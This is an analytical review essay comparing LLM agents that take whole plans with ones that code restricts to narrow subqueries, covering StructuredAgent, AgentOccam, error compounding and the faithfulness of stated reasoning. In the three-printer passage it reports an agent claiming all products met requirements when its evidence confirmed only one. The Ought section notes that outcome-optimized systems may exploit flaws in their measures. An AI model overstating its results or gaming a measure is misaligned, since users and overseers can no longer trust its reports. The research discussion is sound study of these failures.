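# Restricting Language Models to Narrow Subqueries Instead of Whole Plans: Effects on Interpretability and Robustness

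## What it means to restrict a model to subqueries

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers build such models into larger programs that carry out long tasks, such as shopping on a website, repairing software or answering a question from a pile of documents. These tasks need a plan, which can be handled by the model or by ordinary code. In whole-plan generation, the model writes the complete sequence or tree of steps and decides when to change it. In the alternative design, code holds the plan and sends the model subqueries, which are single calls with a fixed purpose, a limited input and a prescribed form of answer. The controller is whatever picks the next step and keeps the record of the plan, whether that is code or the model itself.

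Supporters of the subquery design say it makes a system easier to inspect and less likely to fail. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes both claims for a web-browsing program of the same name. But "interpretable" and "robust" each cover several properties, and a system can have one of these properties without the others.

### Three printers, two ways

One of the shopping tasks that Lobo and colleagues wrote is to find three printers on Amazon. Each must be wireless, cost under $150, support AirPrint (Apple's wireless printing standard) and print borderless 4×6 photos.

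Suppose first that the model manages everything. It reads the request and the current page, writes a plan (search, open the likely results, check the specifications, report) and starts clicking. After each new page, it decides whether to carry on, change the plan or stop. If the third printer lacks AirPrint, the model has to detect this, keep the two printers it has already checked, and go back to the search results. Nothing outside the model makes it do so, and if it stops with two suitable printers and a guess for the third, the program stops too.

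Now suppose that code stores the plan as a tree whose root is the whole task. The code prompts the model to break down the root, and the model returns subgoals: search, verify three candidates, and write up the result. Some nodes are AND nodes, which succeed only if all their children do. Others are OR nodes, which hold alternatives and need only one to succeed. The leaves are single browser actions. When the third printer fails on AirPrint, the code marks that node as failed and prompts the model for a repair, leaving the nodes for the first two printers unchanged.

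In the second version, the model still reads the pages, proposes the subgoals and judges whether a printer qualifies. But it can't drop a branch without leaving a record in the tree, and it can't end the run while the code still has open nodes to process.

### Three decisions that come apart

The two versions differ in three separate ways: who chooses the decomposition (the split into smaller tasks), who keeps the record and picks the next step, and how much context each call receives.

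The best-known distinction is based mostly on the second of these. *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024, separates workflows, in which models and tools run "through predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps.

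In prompt chaining, the simplest workflow, the programmer fixes the steps in advance, such as writing an outline, checking it, and then writing the document. Code then controls both the decomposition and the order. Anthropic also counts "orchestrator-workers" as a workflow, but there a central model splits the task into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand, such as edits to particular files in a program. The code fixes only the outer pattern of splitting, delegating and combining. StructuredAgent also divides control between the model and the code. The model proposes every subgoal and the code manages the tree, but the model partly determines the order of work too, because its scores decide which alternative under an OR node the code tries first.

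StructuredAgent gives the model a broad context. A call that expands one node receives the full task, its constraints, the current web page, a summary of progress, the notes so far and a description of the neighbouring nodes. An isolated context, by contrast, holds only what the subquery is expected to need, such as a product page and the question of whether the printer supports AirPrint. Isolation keeps earlier mistakes and irrelevant text out of the call, but it also leaves out any necessary information the programmer failed to foresee. For example, another task in the same set requires three pressure cookers, each from a different brand, and a call given only one product page can't check that the brands differ.

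So evidence about a system that is narrow in one respect doesn't automatically carry over to a system that is narrow in another.

### The four operations

Most of the subqueries in a tree-keeping system do one of four jobs.

In node expansion, the model lists the subgoals, alternatives or actions under one point of a plan. In StructuredAgent, the model must also state the node's type, and it scores each alternative under an OR node between 0 and 1 for its chance of success.

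In node repair, the model proposes how to change one failed part of a plan while the rest stays as it is. It may remove children that no longer make sense and add ones it hasn't tried. The code allows a limited number of repairs per node, then abandons the node and passes the failure to its parent.

In a completion check, the model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a subgoal has been achieved, with a reason. At the root of the tree, its instructions are to compare every recommended item with every stated constraint.

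Pruning removes a branch so that the program doesn't explore it further. StructuredAgent prunes both by a fixed rule and by the model's judgement. When one child of an AND node fails, the code discards the siblings still waiting, since that attempt can no longer succeed. After each browser action, the code also prompts the model with the entire tree to identify branches that have become irrelevant or redundant, which is a very broad question for a subquery. A wrongly pruned branch is hard to recover, because the repair instructions tell the model not to add pruned children back.

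*A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list of roles for a model in hierarchical planning, the branch of automated planning that breaks high-level tasks into lower-level ones. Before planning starts, a model can state the problem in a formal language. During planning, it can be the whole planner, guide a separate planner with a first draft or a set of preferences, or work inside a search algorithm. Its roles inside a search include expansion, selection of the next action, scoring of states, backtracking and pruning. After planning ends, it can translate or explain the finished plan.

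The list names expansion and pruning, and repair looks like a mixture of backtracking and fresh expansion. The list has no entry for completion checks, and Puerta-Merino and colleagues name plan monitoring and exception handling as areas still to explore. The way the field defines a planning problem explains the gap. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $T$ from a state and an action to the next state, a starting state, and a set of goal states $G \subseteq S$. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start into $G$. If someone has written $G$ down, code can test whether a state belongs to it without using a model. But nobody has written down the set of all situations in which a shopper has three suitable printers, so the program has to query the model,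 and its test of success is only as reliable as the model.

(Both groups also judged models to be poor standalone planners. Puerta-Merino and colleagues got 25 correct plans for 614 problems from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. That result is too old to count for much against whole-plan generation today.)

### What "interpretable" can mean

The weakest sense requires only a readable record. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. The scores are independent, so reasoning in a foreign language can be illegible and still have perfect coverage. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a practical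 test of whether a weaker model can continue successfully when given part of the reasoning.

A model's stated reasoning can be readable without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which that reasoning actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information passes from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful when information goes directly from the prompt to the answer. To test for this shortcut, researchers plant a misleading hint in the prompt and look for any acknowledgment of its influence. In the experiments that *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews, they cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or paraphrase it, and check how the answer responds. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) makes such tests more precise by designing each intervention to have a known target answer.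 A change to that answer is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy.

In a system that runs on subqueries, the tree faithfully records control flow, since the code moved to the next node because the last one was marked "success". But the code acts only on the model's verdict that a node is complete and ignores its explanation, so the explanation may not reflect the model's actual reasons, as with any other model output. Broad context makes this easier. A model that sees the whole shopping task in every call could settle on a printer early and fit its later verdicts to that choice, which is harder if each call sees only one specification and one question.

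For engineers, the most important sense is error localization, which means finding the step at which a failed run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. Step-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a person or model names the right step. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling 184 failures by hand, and the best automatic method at the time found the right step in 14.2% of cases. Models have improved considerably since. On the same benchmark, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports best scores of 52% on short runs, which average 9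 steps, and 39% on long ones, which average 29.

Faulty steps are easier to find when the log records what each call saw as well as what it answered. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with both recorded. With the full record, including the system's configuration, its method found the faulty step 30% of the time. Without the inputs the figure was 19%, and with outputs alone it was 17%. The team captured the inputs by intercepting requests to the model, which works just as well for a free-running agent, so good logs don't require a subquery design. If subquery designs have an advantage here, it is that their limited inputs leave less to read at each step.

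Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks define fault differently. If one component makes a mistake and a later one that is supposed to catch it doesn't, Chen and colleagues blame the later one. In a system with many completion checks, that rule will attribute many of the failures to the checks.

### What "robust" can mean

Robustness also has several measures. The per-step error rate is the chance that the model gets a step wrong when every earlier step was right. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure, step accuracy, which is the share of steps done correctly whether or not the earlier ones were. To separate execution from planning, they gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. In each turn, the models had to look up one or more words and add their numbers to a running total. Even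 Qwen3-32B, the best model in their first experiment, was almost perfect on the first step but had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

Recovery is a separate ability, which Lobo and colleagues measure as the share of repair attempts that return a failed node to a passing state. The figure needs some care because, for an AND node, the model itself confirms the pass through a completion check.

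Sinha and colleagues tested resistance to misleading input by rewriting a conversation's history so that a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the fraction of wrong answers rose, even for very large models, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering held steady even when the whole history was wrong. Removing the history helped the models that don't reason first. These results are a decent argument for giving narrow context to a model that answers directly, and a much weaker one for a model that reasons first. They don't cover a web page that contains a false specification, which misleads in a different way.

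### Why compounding errors don't settle it

The usual argument for small steps starts from how errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The probability of success falls to $s$ after about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. It reaches 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so small gains in per-step accuracy make much longer tasks feasible.

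Anthropic's warning about compounding errors concerns agents, but the formula doesn't depend on who holds the plan. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument that gives the same 37% for one long answer, counting tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) instead of steps. A 100-step plan has 100 places to go wrong whether it is in a single answer or spread over 100 calls.

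The formula also rests on assumptions that often fail. It takes errors to be equally likely at every step, independent of one another and never corrected. Sinha and colleagues found errors that breed further errors, which makes the real curve steeper. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that for long texts it is gentler, because only a small share of tokens, around 9% in one study they cite, depends on distant context. They propose

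$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key decisions with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$ and the rest have a much lower rate $e_{\text{non}}$. With nine key tokens in a hundred, a 1% error rate on those and none elsewhere, success is 91% instead of 37%. Nobody has yet measured all three quantities on a single benchmark, so this is a model of what might be happening and not a fit to data. Still, long single answers did hold up better in 2025 than the pessimistic formula suggests. In the running-total task GPT-5 could process 2,176 steps in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, although additions of that kind don't strictly have to be done in sequence.

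Splitting a task therefore helps only if it changes one of the numbers. A shorter input may raise $p$. Code can send the model the same small question several times and take a vote. A check can catch a mistake before the next step builds on it. If each step is 99% reliable, checks catch nine in ten errors, and every repair works, the effective rate is 99.9% and 100 steps succeed 90% of the time. But the checks and expansions are calls too. If they raise the number of calls from 100 to 200 and any error is fatal, success at 99% per call falls to 13%.

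## Web agents: StructuredAgent compared with AgentOccam

Lobo and colleagues compared StructuredAgent with AgentOccam, an older web agent in which the model edits its own plan. This comparison is the most direct test of whether the model should manage the plan itself. Both agents read web pages as text and act through a short list of browser commands, and in most of the experiments both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they differ in how many calls they make and how long they keep trying, so the headline results are harder to interpret than they appear.

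### A plan that the model edits

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOccam*, argued that web agents had become too complicated. Other groups were adding planners, reviewers, search procedures and hand-written strategies, which often worked on the sites they were written for and failed elsewhere. Yang and colleagues let the model choose one action at a time and changed only what it reads and which commands it can use. They removed commands that models tend to misuse, such as hovering and scrolling, and stripped repeated text out of the pages. In their notation, the whole agent is

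$$\pi(g(a_t)\mid h_t)=\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a_t\mid f(h_t)),$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed up to step $t$, $f$ is a fixed rule that condenses it into a prompt, $a_t$ is the model's output, and $g$ is a fixed rule that turns this output into a browser command. The formula leaves no room for a program that decides which question to put to the model next.

The model plans with two extra commands, `branch` and `prune`, which are in the same list as `click` and `type`. `branch` adds a subplan under an existing one, and `prune` abandons the current subplan and returns to an earlier one, with a stated reason. For example, one task is to open the user's latest issue with "feature" in its title on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and check whether it is closed. The model first branched from the root to a subplan for reaching the Issues page. Under that, it later added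 one subplan for searching and another for opening the issue. Whenever a new subplan starts, the code drops the steps taken for earlier subplans from the prompt, so the model also changes what its later prompts contain when it edits the plan.

The model hardly ever used the branch and prune commands. Yang and colleagues tested AgentOccam on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, a GitLab site and a map. With GPT-4-Turbo, the agent took about 7,300 actions, of which 34 were branches and 47 were prunes. At least nine tasks in ten therefore had no plan edits, and their plan tree was a single root node. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have used the commands more often. Still, comparing AgentOccam with StructuredAgent is probably closer to comparing almost no explicit plan with a plan kept by code than to comparing two ways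 of managing a tree.

At the time, the results were good evidence for a simple design. AgentOccam completed 43.1% of the tasks, against 16.5% for the benchmark's own basic agent using the same model and 37.2% for the best earlier system, which used several agents and a tree search. (Yang and colleagues had corrected some faulty answer checks, and they reran the basic agent with the same corrections.) Making AgentOccam more complex by adding hand-written strategies from SteP, an earlier web agent, lowered its score to 41.1%. In one task, a hint about finding the full list of forums led the agent to leave the right forum repeatedly.

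AgentOccam's other addition raised its score to 45.7%. The model listed several possible actions at each step, and a second call picked the best one. That second call is a subquery, so even AgentOccam, the best-known argument for a simple agent, gains a little from asking a narrow question.

### A tree that the code keeps

StructuredAgent sends the model five kinds of subquery. Four handle expansion, repair, completion checks and pruning, and the pruning call (the global tree update) can also reword nodes. The fifth, an observation summarizer, condenses each new page into notes and a progress report. Later calls depend heavily on this text because the full history of pages is too long to include. For example, if the summarizer omits that a printer supports AirPrint, later calls won't have that fact unless the agent goes back to the page.

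The code chooses its next step using a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Each item pairs a node of the tree with one of three states: entering, exiting or failed. An entering node still needs work. An exiting node's children have been processed, and the node is ready to be evaluated. A failed node needs a repair, an alternative or removal.

Lobo and colleagues trace a run on the task of finding a vegan chocolate brownie recipe with a rating of at least 4 on allrecipes.com:

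1. The code takes the root off the stack in the entering state and requests an expansion. The model returns an AND node with three ordered children: type a search, select a recipe, and note it down.
2. The code puts the root back in the exiting state and stacks the three children on top of it, so the root will come up again only after they are finished.
3. The search is a single browser action. The code runs it and marks it successful.
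4. The model expands "select a recipe" into an OR node with two alternatives, Recipe A (score 1.0) and Recipe B (score 0.95). The code stacks only Recipe A. The click works, the OR node succeeds, and the code never tries Recipe B.
5. The code runs the action that notes the recipe. The root then comes up in the exiting state, the completion check returns "complete", and the run ends.

The design differs most from AgentOccam in how it handles failure, though nothing fails in this trace. If the click on Recipe A failed, the code would prune that action, return the browser to the page it started from, and try Recipe B. If that failed too, the code would request a repair, and the model could propose recipes it hadn't tried. When the revision budget (the limit on repairs) for "select a recipe" runs out, the code prunes the node, deletes the next step because there is no recipe to note down, and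 passes the failure up to the root. The root has its own revision budget, so the model can then repair the plan at a higher level, for instance with a different search. The run fails only if the root also runs out of repairs or the agent reaches its overall step limit.

These labels don't reliably show whether a step met the user's requirements. A browser action counts as successful if the command runs, so clicking on Recipe A succeeds whether or not the recipe is vegan, and the OR node above it then succeeds too. Lobo and colleagues apply the strict completion check only to the root because they found that applying it to every AND node caused too many needless retries. The root check is therefore the main safeguard against accepting Recipe A if its rating turns out to be 3.6. But once the root has used up its repairs, the code marks it successful without another check if all its children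 succeeded.

### The model still chooses the subgoals

The code enforces the tree's logic, but the model supplies the tree's contents. In one example from Lobo and colleagues, the task is to find driving directions from the city whose team won the Super Bowl in 1980 to the city whose team won it in 1991. The model skipped looking up the winners, assumed the cities were Pittsburgh and Washington, and planned a route between them. Every part of that plan can run without an error. In a second version, a person inspects the tree and inserts subgoals for looking up each champion, and the agent returns a route from Pittsburgh to East Rutherford, New Jersey. The example illustrates how a person could step in, but Lobo and colleagues did not measure how often people would notice such a mistake.

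A subtler error appears in a tree that the StructuredAgent paper prints in full. The task is to find three fashion trends for the festival of Diwali on Pinterest, with shoes and a purse to match the colour of each. The model created an OR node for finding purses in pink, green and peach, but it should have been an AND node because the task required all three. The code applied the rule for OR nodes and marked the node successful after the peach search alone. The agent searched for the pink and green purses in later parts of the tree, so the mistake didn't ruin the run.

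This example supports the claim about interpretability better than the claim about robustness. A reader who knows what AND and OR mean can find the error quickly in the printed tree, and more easily than in a list of clicks. The code can't detect the error because it has no independent record of what the task requires.

StructuredAgent's least favourable result came with Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed 40.1% of 281 WebArena tasks, compared with 39.9% for AgentOccam, and was ahead only on shopping. Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that a poor expansion can make a whole subtree fail. They think Kimi-K2 is worse than Claude at splitting up tasks and ranking alternatives, so the tree gives it less useful guidance. That is plausible, but they didn't score the decompositions separately, so the result shows only that StructuredAgent's advantage doesn't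 carry over to every model.

### Success rates

The table gives the main comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals where Lobo and colleagues report them. The backbone is Claude 3.5 Sonnet except in the Kimi-K2 row.

| Test | Tasks | StructuredAgent | AgentOccam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, overall | 630 | 53% (49–56) | 46% (43–50) |
| WebArena, shopping | 192 | 53% (46–60) | 38% (31–45) |
| WebArena, forum | 114 | 73% (64–80) | 60% (51–69) |
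| WebArena, GitLab | 196 | 46% (39–53) | 47% (40–54) |
| WebArena, map | 128 | 45% (37–53) | 46% (38–55) |
| WebArena-Verified Hard | 255 | 35.7% | 27.8% |
| WebArena subset with Kimi-K2 | 281 | 40.1% | 39.9% |
| Amazon, model judges | 100 | 54.7% | 44.7% |
| Other live sites, model judges | 89 | about 78% | about 80% |
| Hard Amazon tasks, human judge | 60 | 56.7% | 55.0% |

StructuredAgent completes about 40 more WebArena tasks than AgentOccam, and the whole gain comes from the shop and the forum. Lobo and colleagues attribute the ties on the map and GitLab to simpler navigation on those sites. Their results on WebArena-Verified Hard, a selection of difficult tasks with audited answer checks, don't fit this explanation well. On that benchmark, GitLab accounts for 12 of StructuredAgent's 20 extra successes, with a success rate of 51.8% against AgentOccam's 30.4%, while the gain on the shop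 shrinks to under 4 percentage points. This time they list GitLab among the sites with the most complex workflows. The hard GitLab tasks may well be different in kind from the rest, but because the explanation changes with the result, it has little predictive value. Neither agent completed any of the 48 hard tasks that involve more than one site.

The 7.8-point gap on the hard set is also less certain than it looks. Lobo and colleagues report $p = 0.037$ from a one-sided test, which tests only whether StructuredAgent is better. A two-sided test would roughly double that p-value. If the two agents' results are treated as independent samples, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 16 points.

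The Amazon result is even weaker. Of the 100 tasks, 40 come from WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, and Lobo and colleagues wrote the other 60, each with several constraints. Three language models judged the results. By the same rough method, the interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −4 to +24. A flat agent, which had no tree and received its full history of actions, scored 42.7%, only 2 points behind AgentOccam. On the shorter WebVoyager tasks on other sites, StructuredAgent and AgentOccam were level, as one would expect if planning matters only when the agent has a lot to keep track of.

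A human annotator from outside the team also read each run on the 60 hard Amazon tasks and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The scores of 56.7% and 55.0% correspond to 34 and 33 tasks. The order is the same as with the model judges, but a difference of one task is no evidence that either agent is better. In all three model judges' ratings of the same 60 tasks, AgentOccam satisfied a larger share of the individual constraints, by roughly 3 to 6 points.

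The three-printer task, which belongs to this set, shows why the human and model verdicts can differ. AgentOccam recommended three printers and stated that all met the requirements, but the pages it had visited confirmed this for only one. StructuredAgent also returned three printers, but stated that none fully met the requirements. The annotator passed AgentOccam and failed StructuredAgent, while the model judge, which had to find evidence for each specification in the pages, failed both. Confident answers may therefore inflate the human-judged figures. A shopper would probably prefer StructuredAgent's honest answer, but a simple success rate counts it the same as any other failure.

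### Repair does most of the work

Lobo and colleagues tested which parts of StructuredAgent help by switching off repair, OR alternatives, or both, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the backbone. They used the 40 Amazon tasks from WebVoyager as an easy set and their own 60 tasks as a hard set, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus to judge success.

| Version | Easy: Gemini | Easy: Opus | Hard: Gemini | Hard: Opus | Browser steps, hard |
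|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and alternatives | 68.3% | 67.5% | 38.3% | 14.5% | 43 |
| Repair only | 75.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 46 |
| Alternatives only | 65.0% | 50.0% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 11 |
| Neither | 60.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 12 |

On the hard tasks, repair more than doubles the success rate, as scored by Gemini. Alternatives without repair make no reliable difference. Repair alone does better than the full system in two of the four comparisons and worse in the other two, so the results don't support Lobo and colleagues' conclusion that the two mechanisms have complementary benefits. One reason is that the model almost never created alternatives. On the hard tasks, the full system's trees averaged 80 nodes, of which only 0.6 were OR nodes, so the OR part of the AND/OR tree has had little testing.

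Repairs were mostly local, and the agent usually kept its plan instead of starting again. On the hard set, between 88% and 96% of planned nodes stayed in the tree. In the full system, 37% of repair attempts on hard tasks and 44% on easy ones returned the failed node to a passing state. With repair alone, the rates were 43% on hard tasks and 70% on easy ones. The strict check applies only at the root, so a lower node can pass simply because its new actions ran. The recovery rate therefore probably overstates how many problems the model solved.

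A more serious problem is that the agent took about four times as many browser steps on hard tasks with repair switched on, as the last column of the table shows. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of repairing a particular node from the benefit of trying for longer. One control would be to let the version without repair restart from scratch until it had used 43 steps. If that closed most of the gap, most of the benefit would come from trying for longer, which doesn't need a tree.

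Persistence is still an advantage of having code in charge. In the Diwali task, for example, AgentOccam ran almost the same search for pink shoes five times, found accessories for two trends, and then stopped, reporting that it had failed on the third. StructuredAgent found accessories for all three in fewer steps. But a much smaller change might achieve something similar, such as a rule in AgentOccam that refuses the `stop` command until a completion check has passed.

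The two judges also gave very different success rates. Gemini passed 38.3% of the full system's hard runs and Opus passed 14.5%. That gap is larger than any difference between StructuredAgent and AgentOccam in the previous table, so success rates from different judges shouldn't be compared.

### A blinded test of diagnosis

Lobo and colleagues also tested whether the tree makes failures easier to diagnose, which few groups that claim interpretability have done. For 15 Amazon tasks that both agents had failed, Claude Opus 4.6 read each run and wrote a diagnosis with a root cause, the critical steps and a recommended fix. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the two diagnoses for each task, labelled only "Agent A" and "Agent B" in random order. So that the result wouldn't depend on one phrasing, the team used four versions of the diagnosis prompt and four of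 the comparison prompt, which produced up to 240 verdicts per judge on each quality.

The judges preferred the StructuredAgent diagnoses on every quality. The margin was largest on precision, meaning how exactly a diagnosis locates the failure. StructuredAgent won 90.1% of the precision verdicts that weren't ties (363 to 40, with 73 ties). It won 78.5% on overall preference, again excluding ties. The result was less clear on whether an engineer could fix the agent without rereading the run, because more than half of those verdicts were ties.

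The design's strengths are that the labels hide which agent is which and that the judges are different models from the one that wrote the diagnoses. But the reported significance, $p < 10^{-36}$ for overall preference, is far too strong, because it treats hundreds of verdicts as independent when they are repeated readings of the same 15 pairs of failures. The number of tasks is a better guide to the amount of evidence. If StructuredAgent's diagnosis were better on 12 of the 15 tasks, for instance, a sign test would give a one-sided $p$ of about 0.02. That would still be some evidence, but the result could plausibly reflect chance or peculiarities of shopping tasks.

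A second problem is that the diagnosing model received different material for each agent. It received the sequence of steps and the agent's notes for both, but for StructuredAgent it also received the tree, with a status on every node. The comparison therefore shows that a labelled tree is useful extra input, but not that StructuredAgent's behaviour is easier to understand. To test that, one could remove the tree from StructuredAgent's record, or have a model build a tree from AgentOccam's steps after the run. If a tree built after the run worked as well, engineers could have the diagnostic benefit without changing how the agent plans.

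The judges also had no correct answer to compare each diagnosis with. They rated how precisely it pointed to a failure, but a precise diagnosis can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for attributing failures is stricter, because correcting the named step must turn the failure into a success. The experiment didn't test the diagnoses this way, and it didn't examine whether the model's stated reasons for its decisions are faithful.

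Finally, the choice of the 15 failures favoured StructuredAgent. Lobo and colleagues chose tasks on which the code had pruned StructuredAgent's root node, so the tree recorded that the run had failed and usually where. Failures in which the agent recommends an unsuitable product but every node is marked "success" are more troublesome, because the labels could mislead a diagnosing model.

### Extra calls, missing tasks and old models

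StructuredAgent makes at least three calls for an ordinary browser action, one each to turn the node into a command, summarize the new page, and update the tree, while AgentOccam makes one. Lobo and colleagues acknowledge the overhead, and their timings on WebArena show longer runs with more extreme delays, but they did not compare the agents at equal compute. The judge experiment in *AgentOccam* suggests that the extra calls matter, since adding one at each step raised the score by 2.6 points without changing what managed the plan.

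(AgentOccam isn't especially fast either. When *WebNavigator* (2026) reran it with Claude Sonnet 4, it averaged 643 seconds per task, against 192 for WebArena's basic agent, even though it took fewer steps.)

The missing WebArena tasks are a smaller worry. Lobo and colleagues ran 630 of the 812 tasks, leaving out the shop's administration site and tasks that they say agents failed because of website or checking errors. The administration site has 182 tasks, exactly the number left out. In its original test, AgentOccam did slightly better on that site than on the whole benchmark, so leaving the site out may have lowered its score slightly. But WebArena-Verified Hard includes administration tasks, and StructuredAgent was slightly ahead on those as well, at 15.1% against 11.3%.

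The age of the backbone is a much bigger limitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and by 2026 agents that manage their own plans were scoring far above the results in the first table. In *ActionEngine*, Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic that decides each step for itself, and it completed 82.7% of 655 WebArena tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 67.3% for that model on WebArena-Verified, the audited version of the benchmark. Neither test used exactly the same tasks as Lobo and colleagues, and the second figure is not for the hard subset. Even so, the gap between StructuredAgent's 53% and Claude Code's 82.7% is much larger than the 7 points that separated the two designs on the old model.

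Better models could make the tree more or less useful. They write better decompositions, which StructuredAgent depends on, but they are also less likely to miss a constraint or stop early, the faults it was designed to correct. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, StructuredAgent still scored higher than AgentOccam on Amazon tasks, 46.7% to 38.9%. Lobo and colleagues used a newer backbone, Haiku 4.5, only in the ablation, which didn't include AgentOccam, so the gap hasn't been measured with a model close to the current frontier.

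*ActionEngine* also shows that a web agent can work well without asking the model many small questions. Before any task begins, a crawler explores the site and maps its page types, the operations available on each, and where they lead. For each task, the model uses this map to write a complete program in one planning call. Code fills in the individual clicks and runs the program, and the model chooses actions step by step only if something fails. Zhong and colleagues report success on 91.2% of tasks, 8.5 percentage points above Claude Code with the same backbone, at about an eighth of the cost and in a third of the time. The savings cover the cost of the crawl after 39 to 101 tasks.

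This is whole-plan generation, although code controls the execution and the repairs are narrow. The plan is at least as easy to inspect as an AND/OR tree, because it is a short program. But the site must be available to explore in advance, and Zhong and colleagues found that tasks with unpredictable search results are hard to plan completely beforehand. The three-printer task and most of the shopping tasks on which StructuredAgent did best have such results.

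The layout of the interface may matter more than which component holds the plan, as Yang and colleagues argued in 2024. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-Luna throughout and varied how it reads and operates web pages. On a sample of 100 tasks from WebArena-Verified, three browser agents, including AgentOccam, averaged 54.7%. An agent with a search tool and clean page text as well as the browser view reached 74.0%, at about twice the cost. That difference is more than twice any overall gap between StructuredAgent and AgentOccam on WebArena.

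Agents controlled by elaborate code can still achieve strong results. *OpAgent* (2026) combines several specialized agents with models trained for web tasks and completes 71.6% of WebArena tasks. Its developers concede that it depends on extensive prompt engineering and complex orchestration, which take a lot of labour and computation, and they plan to rely more on individual models.

On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the best agents were Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, which each scored 62.3% within a limit of 50 steps. Both are general coding agents that manage their own plans. Comparing either one with StructuredAgent on the same model, with the same limits on calls and steps, would test StructuredAgent's design much better than another comparison on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

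## Answering subquestions in separate contexts

StructuredAgent's tree can't show whether a model that sees the whole task judged each printer on its merits. An older argument for subqueries addresses this problem. If each step is small and a supervisor can see everything that went into it, the supervisor can judge both the answer and how the system reached it.

Ought (2022), the research organization that developed the literature-review tool Elicit, argues for process-based systems over outcome-based ones in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Developers of a process-based system build it from steps that people understand and supervise those steps directly, while developers of an outcome-based system optimize the whole system for good final results. For example, a person deciding whether to take iron supplements clarifies the question, searches for studies, and checks whether each one is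 a randomized trial, covers similar people and has an acceptable risk of bias. They then discard the studies that fail and summarize the rest. A supervisor can check any of these judgements without knowing whether the supplements work.

Ought preferred this kind of supervision for two reasons. Feedback on outcomes is difficult or impossible to get for tasks such as long-range forecasting, and a system optimized for a measured outcome may learn to exploit flaws in the measure. Splitting a task into subqueries doesn't by itself prevent the second problem. If developers later train all the parts together to raise the final score, a part labelled "check the risk of bias" may stop doing that job. Ought conceded that such joint training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that it had displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. A reader who commented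 on Ought's essay suggested that people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome.

(Some early evidence came from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that feedback on each step produced a more reliable model for scoring solutions, though OpenAI didn't know how far this would generalize. The result supports checking steps, but not necessarily putting them in separate calls.)

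### Finding the step that failed

By the end of 2022, several groups had split logical reasoning into fixed modules. Selection-Inference, by Creswell and colleagues, alternates between selecting relevant information and drawing an inference from it. LAMBADA, by Kazemi and colleagues, starts from the statement to be proved and splits it into subgoals until it can prove or disprove each one. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reviews both methods and applies the general idea to Ought's work on scientific papers. In its method, a programmer starts with a simple chain of calls, runs it on papers with known answers, reads the log to find the step that fails, and rewrites that step.

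One of their tasks was to report how well the participants in each arm of a clinical trial kept to their treatment. The first version of the program selected one paragraph as the most relevant and answered from it alone. It was right 53% of the time, and 80% of its errors were false reports that the paper didn't mention the subject. In all 51 of these cases, the team found that the selected paragraph didn't contain the answer, so the error came from the selection step. With perfect selection, accuracy rose to 77%, and the remaining errors came from the answering step. After the team improved both steps, the program scored 70%.

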